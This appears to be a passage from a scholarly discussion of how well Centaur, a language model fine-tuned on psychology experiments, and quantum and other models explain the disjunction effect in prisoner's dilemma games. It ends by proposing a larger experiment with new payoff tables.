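A language model can take in the missing information more easily, because an experimenter can add a sentence about the other player's move. In *Centaur* (2024), Marcel Binz and colleagues further trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model, on Psych-101, a collection of psychology experiments written out as text. According to *Not Even Wrong* (2025), Psych-101 contains about 10 million responses by roughly 60,000 people in 160 experiments.

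Critics accept that Centaur often predicts choices well but dispute what this means. According to *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), Centaur's creators consider the model a candidate for a unified theory of cognition because they think reproducing behaviour indicates some similarity to the processes behind it. *Not Even Wrong: On the Limits of Prediction as Explanation in Cognitive Science* notes that researchers using this method do not design the model themselves. They supply a language model, a text version of the experiment and a training procedure, but no account of how people decide.

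The disjunction effect illustrates the objection. Even if Centaur predicted 63% defection for uninformed players and higher rates for informed ones, researchers would still not know whether people cooperate because they lack a reason to defect, imagine that they can influence the other player, or find the game confusing. They could look for clues by changing the text, such as by saying that the other player chose an hour ago, but they would then need to check the model's answers against people's choices.

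Textbooks and papers have described the original results since 1992, so a language model may have been trained on those descriptions before it was trained on human choices. Its correct predictions for the original payoffs could then come from memorization. New payoffs and new wording would make a fairer test. An average score over 160 experiments cannot replace that test, because it does not show how well the model predicts choices in these two tasks.

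### What a model from the small experiments would have to show

No game in the large collections described here reveals the other player's current move, so none of the collections can be used to measure a disjunction effect. Psych-101 and Centaur are both public, so a modeller can search Psych-101's 160 experiments for a suitable task. Of the experiments covered earlier, Broekaert and colleagues' second gamble experiment has the most choices across known and unknown conditions, with about 12,000 from 822 people. But it has only five payoff sizes, and the possible win is always twice the possible loss. A modeller could fit a model to the choices at four sizes and predict those at the fifth, which would be a modest but useful test.

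Most of the models scored on the small experiments could not be tested on the large collections without an added model. The quarter law, the 2016 network and the balanced network all calculate the unknown rate from the two known rates, which these collections lack, so they would need a separate model to predict the known rates from the payoffs. Pothos and Busemeyer's quantum model is closer to being testable, because its parameter μ depends on the advantage of defecting. Its supporters would still have to specify how μ follows from T − R and P − S when these differ, give a rule for γ, and keep both rules unchanged for every new game.

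Quantum models would also have to predict better than a simple baseline. One such baseline predicts the two known rates from the payoffs, averages them and subtracts a constant estimated from the fitting games. If a quantum model predicts the unknown rate in new games no better than this, its interference term adds nothing useful. To do better, it would have to predict which payoffs make the disjunction effect large and which make it small or absent.

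Such an experiment is feasible with 600 participants. If each made 20 choices, they would supply the 12,000 needed to collect 40 choices per table in each of three conditions, for 100 payoff tables. No one would need to see the same table twice. The rate for any single table in one condition would be uncertain by about 7 percentage points, but the average gap between the unknown-move condition and either known-move condition would be uncertain by only about 1 point. To reveal moves honestly, experimenters could pair participants with people who had played earlier, since almost every table will have had both cooperators and defectors. They should do this in all three conditions, because Hristova and Grinberg's results suggest that the effect may shrink when players know that the other player has already moved.
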